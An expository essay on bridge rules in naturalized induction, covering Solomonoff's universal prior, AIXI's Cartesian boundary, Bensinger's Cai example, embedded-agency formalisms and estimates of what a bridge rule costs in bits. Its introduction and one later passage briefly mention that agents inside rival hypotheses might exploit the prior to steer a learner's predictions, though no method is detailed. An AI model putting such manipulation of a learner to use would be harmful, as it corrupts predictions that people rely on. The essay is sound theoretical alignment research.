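# Bridge rules in naturalized induction and the manipulation of Solomonoff-style priors

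## Background: the universal prior, the Cartesian agent and naturalized induction

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn from observation when it is itself a physical part of the world it is learning about. The best-known mathematical theory of ideal learning, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, instead describes a predictor that stands outside its world and receives a stream of data from it. The predictor gives more weight to explanations of the data that need shorter computer programs, a weighting known as Solomonoff's prior. Applying the theory to a physical learner requires adding a bridge rule, which specifies where in the modelled world the learner's observations come from. A bridge rule lengthens the program, which lowers its weight, and some researchers think that agents inside rival hypotheses could exploit this to steer what the learner predicts.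 The dispute is largely about how many bits the competing programs need.

### The universal prior

In Solomonoff's setting, a predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and before each one it gives a probability for what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast other inductive tasks, such as classification or learning a concept, as sequence prediction.

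The hypotheses are programs. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it U. A program explains the data x if it makes U print x, possibly with more bits after it. The universal prior then gives x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Length is in bits, and "minimal" excludes programs with padding at the end. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added.

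The exponent comes from assuming that all programs of exactly ℓ bits are equally likely. A shorter program of n bits can be followed by any ℓ − n bits of padding without changing what it does, so it accounts for 2^(ℓ−n) of the 2^ℓ programs, a share of 2^(−n). This is also the probability of producing the program with n flips of a fair coin. Treating long programs as equally likely therefore gives more weight to shorter ones, which Rathmanner and Hutter take as a justification of Occam's razor.

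The description length of something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as extra input. If y contains most of the information in x, K(x|y) is small even when K(x) is huge.

One piece of arithmetic recurs in every argument about bridge rules. Take two programs that both reproduce the data so far:

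- Program A has 100 bits, so its weight is 2^(−100).
- Program B has 110 bits, so its weight is 2^(−110).
- The odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A.

If program A is k bits shorter than program B, the prior favors A by odds of 2^k to 1. These odds stay the same while both programs predict the data correctly, and if A makes a mistake, it is ruled out. The odds shift more gradually between hypotheses that only assign probabilities. Each time B correctly predicts a bit with certainty and A gives that bit a probability of 1/2, the odds move by a factor of two towards B, so ten such bits cancel a ten-bit difference in length. A longer hypothesis can overcome its lower prior only with data that it predicts better than shorter hypotheses do.

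### What the prior guarantees

The main theorem rests on a property called dominance. The universal prior can also be written as a weighted sum over all hypotheses μ, where each hypothesis is now a probability distribution over sequences and has weight w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)). (The two forms agree up to a constant factor.) No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term: M(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x), for every hypothesis μ and every sequence x. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses this to bound the mixture's loss. A predictor's loss on each bit is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The total loss of the mixture then exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log w(μ), which is K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is.

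If the true source is deterministic and has description length K, the universal predictor's errors over the infinite future add up to at most K · ln 2, where the error on each bit is one minus the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 693. For sources that involve chance, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the sum of the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities has a similar bound, up to an additive constant. Both theorems assume only that some program could generate the data or its probabilities.

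Data already seen can make the bound on a predictor's future error much smaller. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image with a description length of about a million bits. At first, the bound on total error is of the order of a million. After the image has appeared once, the bound on the remaining error is tiny, because the source is easy to describe given what the predictor has already seen.

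These guarantees limit the total error but not when errors occur, so a predictor can be accurate for a very long time and then fail on one very important bit. Arguments about manipulation by simulators start from this possibility. The guarantees also cover only predictions. The program with the most weight may reproduce the data by a process quite unlike the physical one that produced them. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this no great loss, since in practice only the predictions matter to decisions, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what kind of hypothesis the predictions come from.

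### Two limits on counting bits

The universal prior is uncomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that a computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. We can then build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives one half or less. This sequence is computable because a program generates it, yet the predictor does not converge on it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable. Some procedures approximate M(x) from below, but we can never tell how far they are from the true value. Predictions are ratios of such values and are harder to approximate, because each approximation may be no closer than the last. Any bit count for a hypothesis about physics is thus an estimate. Writing a program shows that the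 description length is at most the program's length, but in general no procedure can confirm that no shorter program exists.

The other limit is the choice of U. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and the theory does not specify which language to use. If machine U can simulate machine V with an interpreter of c bits, then description lengths on U exceed those on V by at most c. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for calling description length objective, but it is a weak guarantee when c is large. If two machines can each simulate the other with a 100-bit interpreter, switching between them changes the description length of any one hypothesis by at most 100 bits, and the gap between two hypotheses by at most 200. The switch therefore cannot reverse a lead of 1,000 bits, but it could reverse a lead of 30.

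c can be arbitrarily large. For any string, however complicated, one can construct a universal machine on which its description length is a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and propose using only "natural" ones, which can be translated into each other by short interpreters. They concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition and that their criterion presupposes an agreed reference machine, which does not exist.

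Defenders of the theory respond to the arbitrary choice of machine by pointing out that predictors built on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. They respond to uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports an argument that the two replies cannot be combined. Putnam's construction shows that every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Different approximations may rule out different sequences, so two of them need not converge.

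Sterkenburg's own critique goes further. The universal predictor is provably reliable because of its dominance, which does not require weights of the form 2^(−length). He cites a representation theorem showing that mixtures with any computable weights yield the same class of predictors, provided no hypothesis has zero weight. The simplicity bias is then one way of describing these predictors, and it is unclear what it contributes to their success. He also argues that the theory gives little guidance to someone building a real system, because any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal on a suitably chosen machine.

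The convergence theorems don't set an exact penalty for a long bridge rule, which depends on the choice of weights and machine. But any prior over all programs must make sufficiently long ones very improbable, because there are infinitely many programs and at most a thousand of them can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. The choice of prior determines how fast the probabilities decline and which of the shorter programs are most probable. This dependence on the prior doesn't undermine an argument that needs a difference of hundreds or thousands of bits on ordinary machines, but it probably does undermine one that depends on a dozen bits.

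### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's scheme from prediction to action with AIXI, an idealised agent. As Soares (2015) describes it in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, each hypothesis is a program that takes the history of the agent's actions and returns the next observation, which includes a numerical reward. AIXI weighs these programs by length, as before, and discards those that conflict with its observations. It then calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and performs the first action of the best sequence. AIXI is also uncomputable, but Soares grants that it solves the problem Hutter set, "minor quibbles" aside.

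In Solomonoff's setting, the agent is separate from its environment and receives observations through a single channel. Hutter adds a second channel for the agent's actions. Both channels are fixed in advance, and nothing else passes between the agent and the world. Such an agent is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

A real machine can be built, damaged, reprogrammed or copied by things in its environment, but AIXI's formalism separates the agent from the environment and cannot represent these events as happening to the agent. AIXI exists from the first turn, and the theory does not describe how it was built. AIXI can model a hammer blow to its processor only as an effect on its data stream, because no event in the environment can change the procedure that chooses its actions. It also cannot represent an engineer rewriting its code between two turns,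 since its planning considers only actions and assumes that the same agent will be there to carry them out. If someone runs the same program on two computers with identical inputs, the formalism still contains one stream of observations and cannot express the question of which computer is receiving it.

Soares illustrates the problem with a game. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or it can crack the box open and take them all. Cracking the box requires a very large computation (reversing a hash, a function designed to be hard to run backwards). The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The outcome therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as on which action it takes. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only the action, so his framework can't represent the game, though it would be easy enough to build.

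### Naturalized induction as an open problem

An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it models, and that world can copy, damage or change it. The *naturalized induction* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work first appeared, defines the problem as building an algorithm that predicts accurately and treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Rob Bensinger wrote the original version of the entry in January 2014. In posts from 2013 and 2014, including "Building Phenomenological Bridges" and "The Problem with AIXI", Bensinger argued that better approximations to AIXI would not solve the problem.

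The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the theory of advanced AI, then took up the question in technical form. It published Soares's report in January 2015, and in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein put "Realistic World-Models" first among the institute's problems in designing reliable agents. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already given a formal account of an agent embedded in space and time in 2012, but Soares objects that their account takes as given a distribution that already expresses the designer's beliefs about the environment, which is what a theory of induction should provide.

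Limiting the computation in Solomonoff's method does not solve the problem. The ideal predictor succeeds partly because it is larger than its world and can consider every computable environment, including the real one. Soares considers a bounded version that examines only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. To examine them, the predictor must itself run for more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains it must do so too, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

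Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) addressed part of this problem in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI, because it considers only computable hypotheses and its opponent is uncomputable. The paper defines variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that can reason about environments containing equally powerful reasoners. This removes the mismatch in power between the agent and its world, but does not give the agent a way to identify which part of the world it is.

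Researchers have not settled what a full solution would look like. Solomonoff's problem specifies a set of environments, a way of scoring predictions and a distribution over the environments, and Soares finds that all three become unclear once the agent is inside the environment. The environments should presumably be those that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm. They should also include the real universe, without assuming that present-day physics describes it correctly. Scoring is hard because an embedded agent can build itself new sensors or rearrange its surroundings to make them more predictable, and it isn't obvious whether either should count as learning well. A simplicity ranking over "possible realities" need not match a ranking of programs by length. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal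 survey of the obstacles, still treated the matter as open, and added that an agent's parts may work against each other.

Solomonoff's programs print their predictions on an output tape, in the same format as the learner's data. A physical universe has no such tape, so even a complete description of its particles and fields is not enough on its own to predict what the learner will see next.

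## How a bridge rule turns a world model into predicted observations

A physical theory gives the state of the world at each moment, such as the positions of particles, the strength of a field at each point or, in a toy universe, which tiles of a grid are black. A learner's data have a different form, such as a string of bits from a camera. To test the theory, the learner needs a bridge rule, which is a function f that maps states of the modelled world to predicted observations. If S(t) is the state at time t, the learner compares the prediction f(S(t)) with the actual observation.

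The bridge rule f must select the small part of the world state S(t) that reaches the learner's sensors and translate it into data. Two identical cameras facing opposite walls of a room obey the same laws and belong to the same world state, but they deliver different pictures. A complete description of the room therefore doesn't determine the next picture until we specify the camera. The rule must also specify how voltages in the state correspond to ones and zeros in the data, since no law of nature makes a high voltage a 1. Without f, a hypothesis about physics gives no probability to any observation, so we can't use Bayes's rule to update the hypothesis's probability.

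Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, likens the mismatch to a type error, such as comparing a number with a word. He uses "bridge hypothesis" for a bridge rule to which the learner assigns a probability that evidence can raise or lower. He argues against building in one bridge as an axiom, because an AI's designers don't know for certain how its perceptions arise from its hardware, the hardware may change, and a learner with a fixed bridge could never correct a mistake in it. A bridge can also concern the agent itself, linking a reading of memory use to the state of its own chips, or a decision to the movement that follows.

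### Cai's two hypotheses

Bensinger's example is an imaginary learner called Cai, whose data are colours that arrive four at a time: CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai starts out believing that its world is a cellular automaton, a three-by-three grid of tiles that change from one moment to the next by fixed local rules. Each tile is white, black or grey, and diagonal neighbours don't affect each other. Cai believes it is the black tile in the centre, so the four colours in each group presumably come from the four tiles next to it, in the order south, west, north, east.

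Hypothesis A has a simple bridge: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, in every direction. Its physics is more complicated:

- Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the other turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

According to hypothesis A, the top row of the grid at the fourth moment is white, white, grey. The middle row is white, Cai, white, and the bottom row is all black. To predict the next observation, we first apply the physics. The tile north of Cai lies between a white tile and a grey one, so it turns black. The tile to the east swaps with the grey corner above it and becomes grey. South stays black and west stays white. This description of Cai's neighbours at the fifth moment is complete, but it contains no colours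 that Cai could compare with its data. The bridge rule converts black, grey, black, white into cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta, so hypothesis A predicts CYCM.

Hypothesis B has simpler physics, in which adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. The bridge is the same as before, except that grey tiles to the north look cyan. A cyan patch in the north is therefore a grey tile that Cai misperceives, rather than a tile that has turned black as in hypothesis A. B also puts a grey tile in the upper-left corner, which Cai can't see. Bensinger presents both hypotheses as accounting for the sixteen colours so far but predicting different ones afterwards.

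Bensinger gives no bit counts, so the numbers below are invented to show how a prior that counts bits would choose between the two.

| | Physics and starting grid | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60 bits | 10 bits | 70 bits |
| Hypothesis B | 40 bits | 25 bits | 65 bits |

Hypothesis B is five bits shorter, so the prior favours it by 2^5, or 32 to 1. This assumes that the exception for northern greys takes 15 bits. If it took 25, hypothesis B would be 75 bits long and the odds would be 32 to 1 against it. Bits in the bridge rule count the same as bits in the physics, so a learner can adopt simpler laws with a more elaborate account of its own senses if that shortens the total.

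The choice between the hypotheses matters once Cai's sensors change. Suppose an engineer replaces the northern sensor with a copy of the eastern one. If hypothesis B is true and the exception was a fault in the old sensor, grey tiles to the north will now look magenta. If hypothesis A is true, the northern tile really does turn black, so Cai will still see cyan. An upgrade that let Cai see the upper-left corner would also distinguish the hypotheses with a single observation. At the fourth moment, that tile is white under hypothesis A and grey under hypothesis B, so a new sensor with the ordinary colour code would show yellow if A is true and magenta if B is true.

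The prediction about the replaced sensor depends on treating the exception as a fact about the sensor. Bensinger's wording mentions only northern greys, so the exception could equally be a fact about the direction. The two interpretations fit all the earlier data equally well, but they would give different predictions if an engineer turned Cai through ninety degrees. A bridge rule that predicts well enough while the hardware stays the same may therefore be too vague once the hardware changes.

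Bensinger warns against both extremes in this trade-off. If the bridge can be arbitrarily complex, one could claim that the universe is a single apricot and link each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If the limit on complexity is too strict, the learner would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because that makes the bridge trivial. A commenter on the post raised a similar case from the philosopher Gary Drescher, in which an elaborate code reads a computation into the atoms of a rock. A code fitted to past observations will almost certainly fail on the next one, and the learner must then lengthen the bridge or give up the rock as its world model. A prior that penalises length handles this kind of bridge well because the bridge has to grow with the data. It is less clear that the prior handles a moderately long but correct bridge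 well.

### The bridge inside an ordinary program

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that print observations, so they need no separate component labelled "bridge". But a program that simulates a physical world must also contain instructions for reading the observations out of the simulation. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* wrote that if the world's state S(t) is computable, AIXI will give weight to programs that compute S(t) and then apply some function f, which finds the machine running AIXI and returns its input bits. The search for short programs produces the bridge, so no designer has to supply it. Another commenter argued that bridges are "not logically required", since one can rewrite any hypothesis as a program about sensations alone that makes the same predictions. On this view, dividing a hypothesis into world and bridge is just a convenience.

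This is correct for prediction, because a program's weight depends on its total length, however the program is divided into physics and bridge. Bensinger's complaint is that such a learner cannot hold certain beliefs. Whatever the program computes internally, the learner always senses n when the program prints n. This fixed link keeps the Cartesian boundary in place. The learner could know everything about the physics of a certain computer and still be unable to represent the fact that a faster processor in that computer would make the learner itself think faster.

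Bensinger's main example is death. He argues that a Solomonoff learner expects its data to continue forever, and that allowing programs to halt wouldn't help much. A halt instruction takes extra bits, and an uninterrupted stream of data gives no evidence for including one. If the instruction took ten extra bits, the halting program would start at odds of 1 to 1,024 against an otherwise identical program that never halts, and those odds wouldn't change until the data stopped.

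This argument is weaker than it looks, because the mathematics allows a history to end. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the standard definition of the universal distribution as a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of all possible next symbols may add up to less than one. The missing probability covers histories that stop, and the question is how much weight they get. A program that simulates physics might stop without any extra code if its bridge fails once the machine it refers to is gone. But some bridges would keep returning values. The commenter who introduced f gave the example of an f that returns the electric field at certain points in space. It still returns values after someone has removed the capacitors that used to be there, so the program goes on predicting data for a learner that no longer exists.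 Nobody has proved which kind of bridge is shorter for a realistic machine.

Other commenters doubted that the problem would matter in practice. They argued that a learner with a good model of the world could infer that some actions lead to permanently low reward, and that people who believe in immaterial souls still avoid dropping anvils on their heads. One reply was that actions also involve a bridge. When AIXI evaluates an action, it inserts that action into the model at the output and calculates what follows. In reality, circuits deeper in the machine compute the action, but in the model those circuits have no function because the inserted action replaces whatever they produce. They still draw power and give off heat next to components that do matter. An agent reasoning this way would protect its output wires but might remove its own processor as a hazard. This seems to me the better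 illustration of the problem, because it arises even if the agent knows a lot about its hardware and wants to preserve it.

### Doing without bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), describes bridge hypotheses as "extremely awkward". If designers draw a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses, they might put it in the wrong place or penalise complexity too heavily on one side of it. A scheme that suits one kind of brain might also fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware and begins to have new kinds of perception.

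He keeps them because learning requires both perceptions, which deliver new information, and expectations, which that information changes. With only perceptions, Cai would see colours without ever expecting anything, and with only a model of the world, it would never revise that model. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and have no way to use them. He also thinks that even if there is only one physics, an agent can still do best with separate representations of what it senses and what it infers.

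The one alternative he takes seriously is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai brought up in response to his first post. A UDT agent chooses a complete policy, a mapping from every possible input to an output, instead of revising its beliefs as data come in. It chooses by considering what the world would be like if its own program implemented that mapping. In one commenter's version, the agent starts with a prior over programs that compute whole worlds and an exact description of its own source code. It then looks for proofs of statements such as "if my program implements this mapping, then the world program behaves in that way". Without being told what a transistor is, the agent may find in the course of a proof that certain events in the world program depend on one another exactly as its outputs depend on its inputs, and so find its own hardware,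 perhaps in several copies.

This removes bridge hypotheses as a separate kind of belief, but the agent's proofs still have to establish much of what those hypotheses specified. The agent still has to recognise which physical events count as its inputs and outputs. The theory also relies on a general ability to reason about mathematical facts, and nobody has specified how that ability would work in realistic cases. It leaves open what the prior over worlds should be. Bensinger said he didn't understand UDT well enough to judge whether it solved the problem.

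The commenter who set out the proposal pointed to another drawback. AIXI's reward is part of its input, but a UDT agent's goals must refer to the world program, and we don't know how the world represents a paperclip at its lowest level. Soares calls this difficulty ontology identification and illustrates it with diamond. It is easy to define a score as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but if the agent's best model of the world is quantum-mechanical and has no component labelled "atom", something must still find the atoms in it. An agent with goals about the world therefore needs two translations from its model, one to its senses and one to the things it values.

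### Formal proposals for an agent inside its world

Soares's report specifies that a solution would take an algorithm and return a score for how well that algorithm learns about the worlds that contain it, but the report does not offer such a solution. Even if "contain" had a satisfactory definition, such a world need not have anything corresponding to Solomonoff's turns and observations, so a bridge must also determine when an observation takes place. Actions are even harder, because if the agent and the world are both deterministic, the agent will do only one thing, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had done something else. AIXI avoids this question because its environments accept any action as input.

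Orseau and Ring's "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012) has no fixed channels. Given a probability distribution over environments, a utility function and the set of programs that a builder could place in the world at the first moment, it selects the program with the highest expected utility. After that moment, the environment runs by its own rules and may alter, copy or erase the program. Wyeth and Hutter describe the agent in the most extreme version as just a collection of bits on the environment's tape.

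Readers disagreed about how much this achieves. In a Facebook discussion that a commenter copied under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI whose notes were the basis of Bensinger's post, called the framework "basically Cartesian" because it gives the agent a separate tape and has no bridging laws. Joshua Fox replied that the separate tape only helped explain the framework, and that the environment uses it like any other memory. Tsvi BT agreed that the definition was not Cartesian. Apart from some details, such as a utility that depends only on the agent's part of the world, he thought it was essentially correct as a standard of what is best, but "just about useless" for finding it. Wyeth and Hutter reached a similar view thirteen years later. They think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence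 because it assumes so little.

Fox and Tsvi BT seem to be right about the tape, but Yudkowsky's point about bridging laws still holds. The framework needs no bridge because no agent inside it has to learn anything in particular. As Soares objected, the distribution already represents the builder's beliefs about the world, which the builder uses to choose a program. If that program is a good learner, it will need some way to relate its data to the world, and the framework does not describe one.

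In *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, Treutlein (2017) looks in the world for whatever has the agent's pattern of inputs and outputs. Such a method takes a model of the world and a description of how the agent responds to its inputs, and returns the places where something responds in the same way. The designer doesn't have to know what the agent is made of, but does have to decide which physical events count as inputs and outputs before comparing behaviour, and that decision is already half of a bridge rule. If the mapping from physical events to inputs and outputs can be arbitrarily complex, Drescher's rock will pass the test. A giant table listing the agent's answers would pass too, though it does none of the agent's reasoning. Copies are another difficulty. Suppose two computers run the same program and have received the same inputs so far, but one is about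 to receive a 0 and the other a 1. A behavioural test finds both, and the learner can't predict its next bit until it has a way to divide its belief between them.

### Variants of AIXI that predict their own actions

Recent formal work has mostly stayed closer to AIXI and changed what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts (observations and rewards), but joint AIXI applies the universal distribution to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, so a single program can account for both. The output is still a policy that maximises expected reward.

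Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can. They use a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps it above a fixed positive value. Joint AIXI's predictor fails because it has to account for the actions as well as the rewards. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis set, so there may be no program that generates the joint history, even when a trivial program generates the rewards from the actions.

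The theorem concerns the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn well when it acts for itself. They also prove that if the predictor is rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to one, it eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments involving chance, but that is also unproved.

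They regard the reflective version of AIXI by Fallenstein and colleagues as a better solution. It gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. The agent's own decisions then fall within its hypothesis set. A later result showed that successive approximations can converge on such an oracle, so a procedure can approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs. However, the agent remains computationally unbounded, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

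*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a more general theory. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about everything else. If the true universe is in the hypothesis set, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The paper constructs a set that meets this condition and includes every computable universe.

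A prior that gives shorter programs more weight favours universes in which other agents resemble the learner, because two similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than two unrelated ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior there is always some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, so each is evidence about the other. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Ordinary AIXI has no comparable reason to connect its choice with the copy's, because it doesn't treat its choice as something the world produces.

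In principle, a learner of this kind can also represent an engineer rewriting its code, as a change in the actions it predicts for itself. But its actions and percepts still occupy fixed places in a string of symbols, and the format of the string determines the boundary between agent and environment. A hypothesis that computes particles and fields must also include instructions for reading both sets of symbols out of them, with one bridge for the sensors and another for the actions. The formalism does not mark those instructions as a bridge, and the prior penalizes their length at the same rate as the length of the laws of physics.

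## What a bridge rule costs in bits, and how the cost distorts learning

### Physics, location and translation

Suppose a robot's learner has found the true hypothesis about its world. This hypothesis is a program, and its length is roughly the combined length of the parts that simulate the physics, locate the robot's camera in the simulation, and translate the physical quantities there into data. The last two parts make up the bridge rule.

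Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives rough figures for physics and location. He guesses that the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, with its twenty or so measured constants and the mathematics it presupposes, would fill about three pages of formal logic. A program that simulated it, very inefficiently, might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He conjectures that the shortest such program is perhaps a tenth of that length. This gives a range of about 16,000 to 160,000 bits.

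Hutter specifies the observer's location by numbering the candidate stars, planets and people. Very roughly 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so a program that sorts them by age can pick out the Sun with a 75-bit index. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and another 33 pick out one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, which Hutter considers tiny.

But an index only helps a program that can recognise stars, planets and people in a simulation made of quantum fields, and the 111 bits don't include the code for recognising them. Coordinates don't need that code. Fixing a point to within a millimetre in a region 90 billion light years across takes about 100 bits for each dimension of space, and fixing the moment to within a millisecond takes about 70 more, so about 370 bits would specify both. However, the camera moves with the Earth at about 30 kilometres a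 second, so a fixed point is correct only for an instant. To follow the camera, the rule must tell it apart from its surroundings, which again requires some description of what a camera is.

Hutter lists the observer's powers of perception as a separate component of a complete theory but leaves them out of his estimate. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of induction designed to do without bridge rules. They judge that a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, though far fewer than a full description of the state of the universe. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that physicists' theories are simple and elegant because they describe fields and particles, while the translation from fields to what a camera sees is "something monstrous".

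The translation might be shorter than this suggests, because the simulation already includes the lens, the sensor and the electronics, and the bridge doesn't have to reproduce what they do. It could ignore light and colour and read the electric charge in the memory cells that hold the finished data. It would still need a definition of charge in terms of the fields, a threshold between 0 and 1, the order and timing of the cells, and a way to follow the chip as it moves. This could take a few hundred bits or many thousands.

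Nobody has measured the length of a bridge rule. If Hutter's lower figure for physics is right, Kosoy and Appel's judgement requires a bridge of more than 16,000 bits, almost all of it translation. But Hutter's figure is also a guess, and the true minimum for physics could be much lower, so we don't know whether the bridge or the physics is longer. The length of the bridge itself matters more for learning than this comparison, because every bit halves the weight of the true hypothesis.

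Hutter also gives a good reason to count the length of the bridge rule. Suppose a universe consists of the whole numbers written in binary and joined into one string. A very short program can write this string, which contains every finite sequence of bits, including a complete record of our universe. To predict anything with it, we would have to specify where in the string we are, which takes as many bits as describing our universe directly. If we didn't count those bits, this useless theory would rank above every theory in physics. Hutter therefore ranks theories by the combined length of two programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts the observer's data from it. Any scheme that doesn't count the length of bridge rules has to exclude the string of whole numbers in some other way.

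### Paying for the bridge in errors

The standard reply to worries about long bridges is that a bridge raises the limit on the learner's total error by only a fixed amount. By the error bound for the universal prior, adding a 1,000-bit bridge to a deterministic hypothesis raises that limit by about 693, however long the learner runs. A camera that sends a million bits a second delivers 1,000 bits in a thousandth of a second. Many of those bits will be redundant because successive frames look alike, but even a 100,000-bit bridge seems acceptable for a machine that will run for years.

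Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves. They answer that the bound describes an ideal predictor, and that for practical algorithms the amount of experience needed can grow much faster than description length. Their example is a game in which an agent must enter an n-digit password. It gets a reward if the password is right and can try again if it is wrong. With binary digits there are 2^n possible passwords, and each failure rules out only one. A 20-bit password takes about half a million attempts on average. Each additional bit doubles that number but makes the true hypothesis only one bit longer.

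The error bound still holds in this game because it covers only predictions. A learner that expects every attempt to fail is right every time until the last, so its predictions are almost perfect even though it earns nothing.

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove a general result of this kind. Their agent knows that its environment is one of N possibilities, and it values early rewards more than later ones. It keeps a list of plausible environments and repeatedly finds the two that disagree most about how much reward some policy would bring. If the disagreement is large, the agent follows that policy for a while, compares the actual reward with both forecasts, and eventually removes an environment whose forecasts are too inaccurate. If no two environments disagree by much, it picks one and acts as if that one were true. With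 high probability, this agent falls noticeably short of the best possible behaviour on at most about N log² N steps, for a fixed standard of accuracy and a fixed discount rate. No algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by more than logarithmic factors. Since n unknown bits allow up to 2^n environments, the worst-case learning time is exponential in description length.

Bridge rules probably don't resemble this worst case, which requires environments that look identical until the agent does one particular thing. A hypothesis that places the camera in the wrong room predicts the wrong picture, and the first frame refutes it along with every other hypothesis that puts the camera in that room, so the learner doesn't have to try 2^n bridges one at a time. The part of the bridge that deals with actions is closer to a password, because a robot that doesn't know which signal drives which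 motor has to experiment. Even then, a wrong signal usually moves something, which gives the robot information. An agent that needs no bridge would also take just as long to find the game's password. The game proves that extra bits can severely harm an agent, but not that the bits in a bridge rule do.

Kosoy and Appel's other example is Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among actions whose rewards are uncertain. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Kosoy and Appel say that the horizon needed to guarantee a given regret grows with the square of the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty.

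The theorem they rely on doesn't quite support this. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, prove that with A possible actions, entropy H and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

√(½ · A · H · T).

Dividing by T gives the average regret per round, which is at most ε once T reaches A · H / (2ε²). For a fixed number of actions, the horizon therefore grows in proportion to the entropy. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, an entropy of 1 requires 500 rounds and an entropy of 2 requires 1,000. In problems where each action has d numerical features and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, a related bound has d in place of A. If d grows in proportion to the entropy, the horizon in that bound grows with the square of the entropy.

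For bridge rules, the definition of H matters more than the exponent. H is the uncertainty about which action is best, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If the agent has only two actions, H never exceeds one bit, even if the correct bridge rule takes 10,000 bits to describe. Details of the bridge rule that don't affect which action is best add nothing to the bound.

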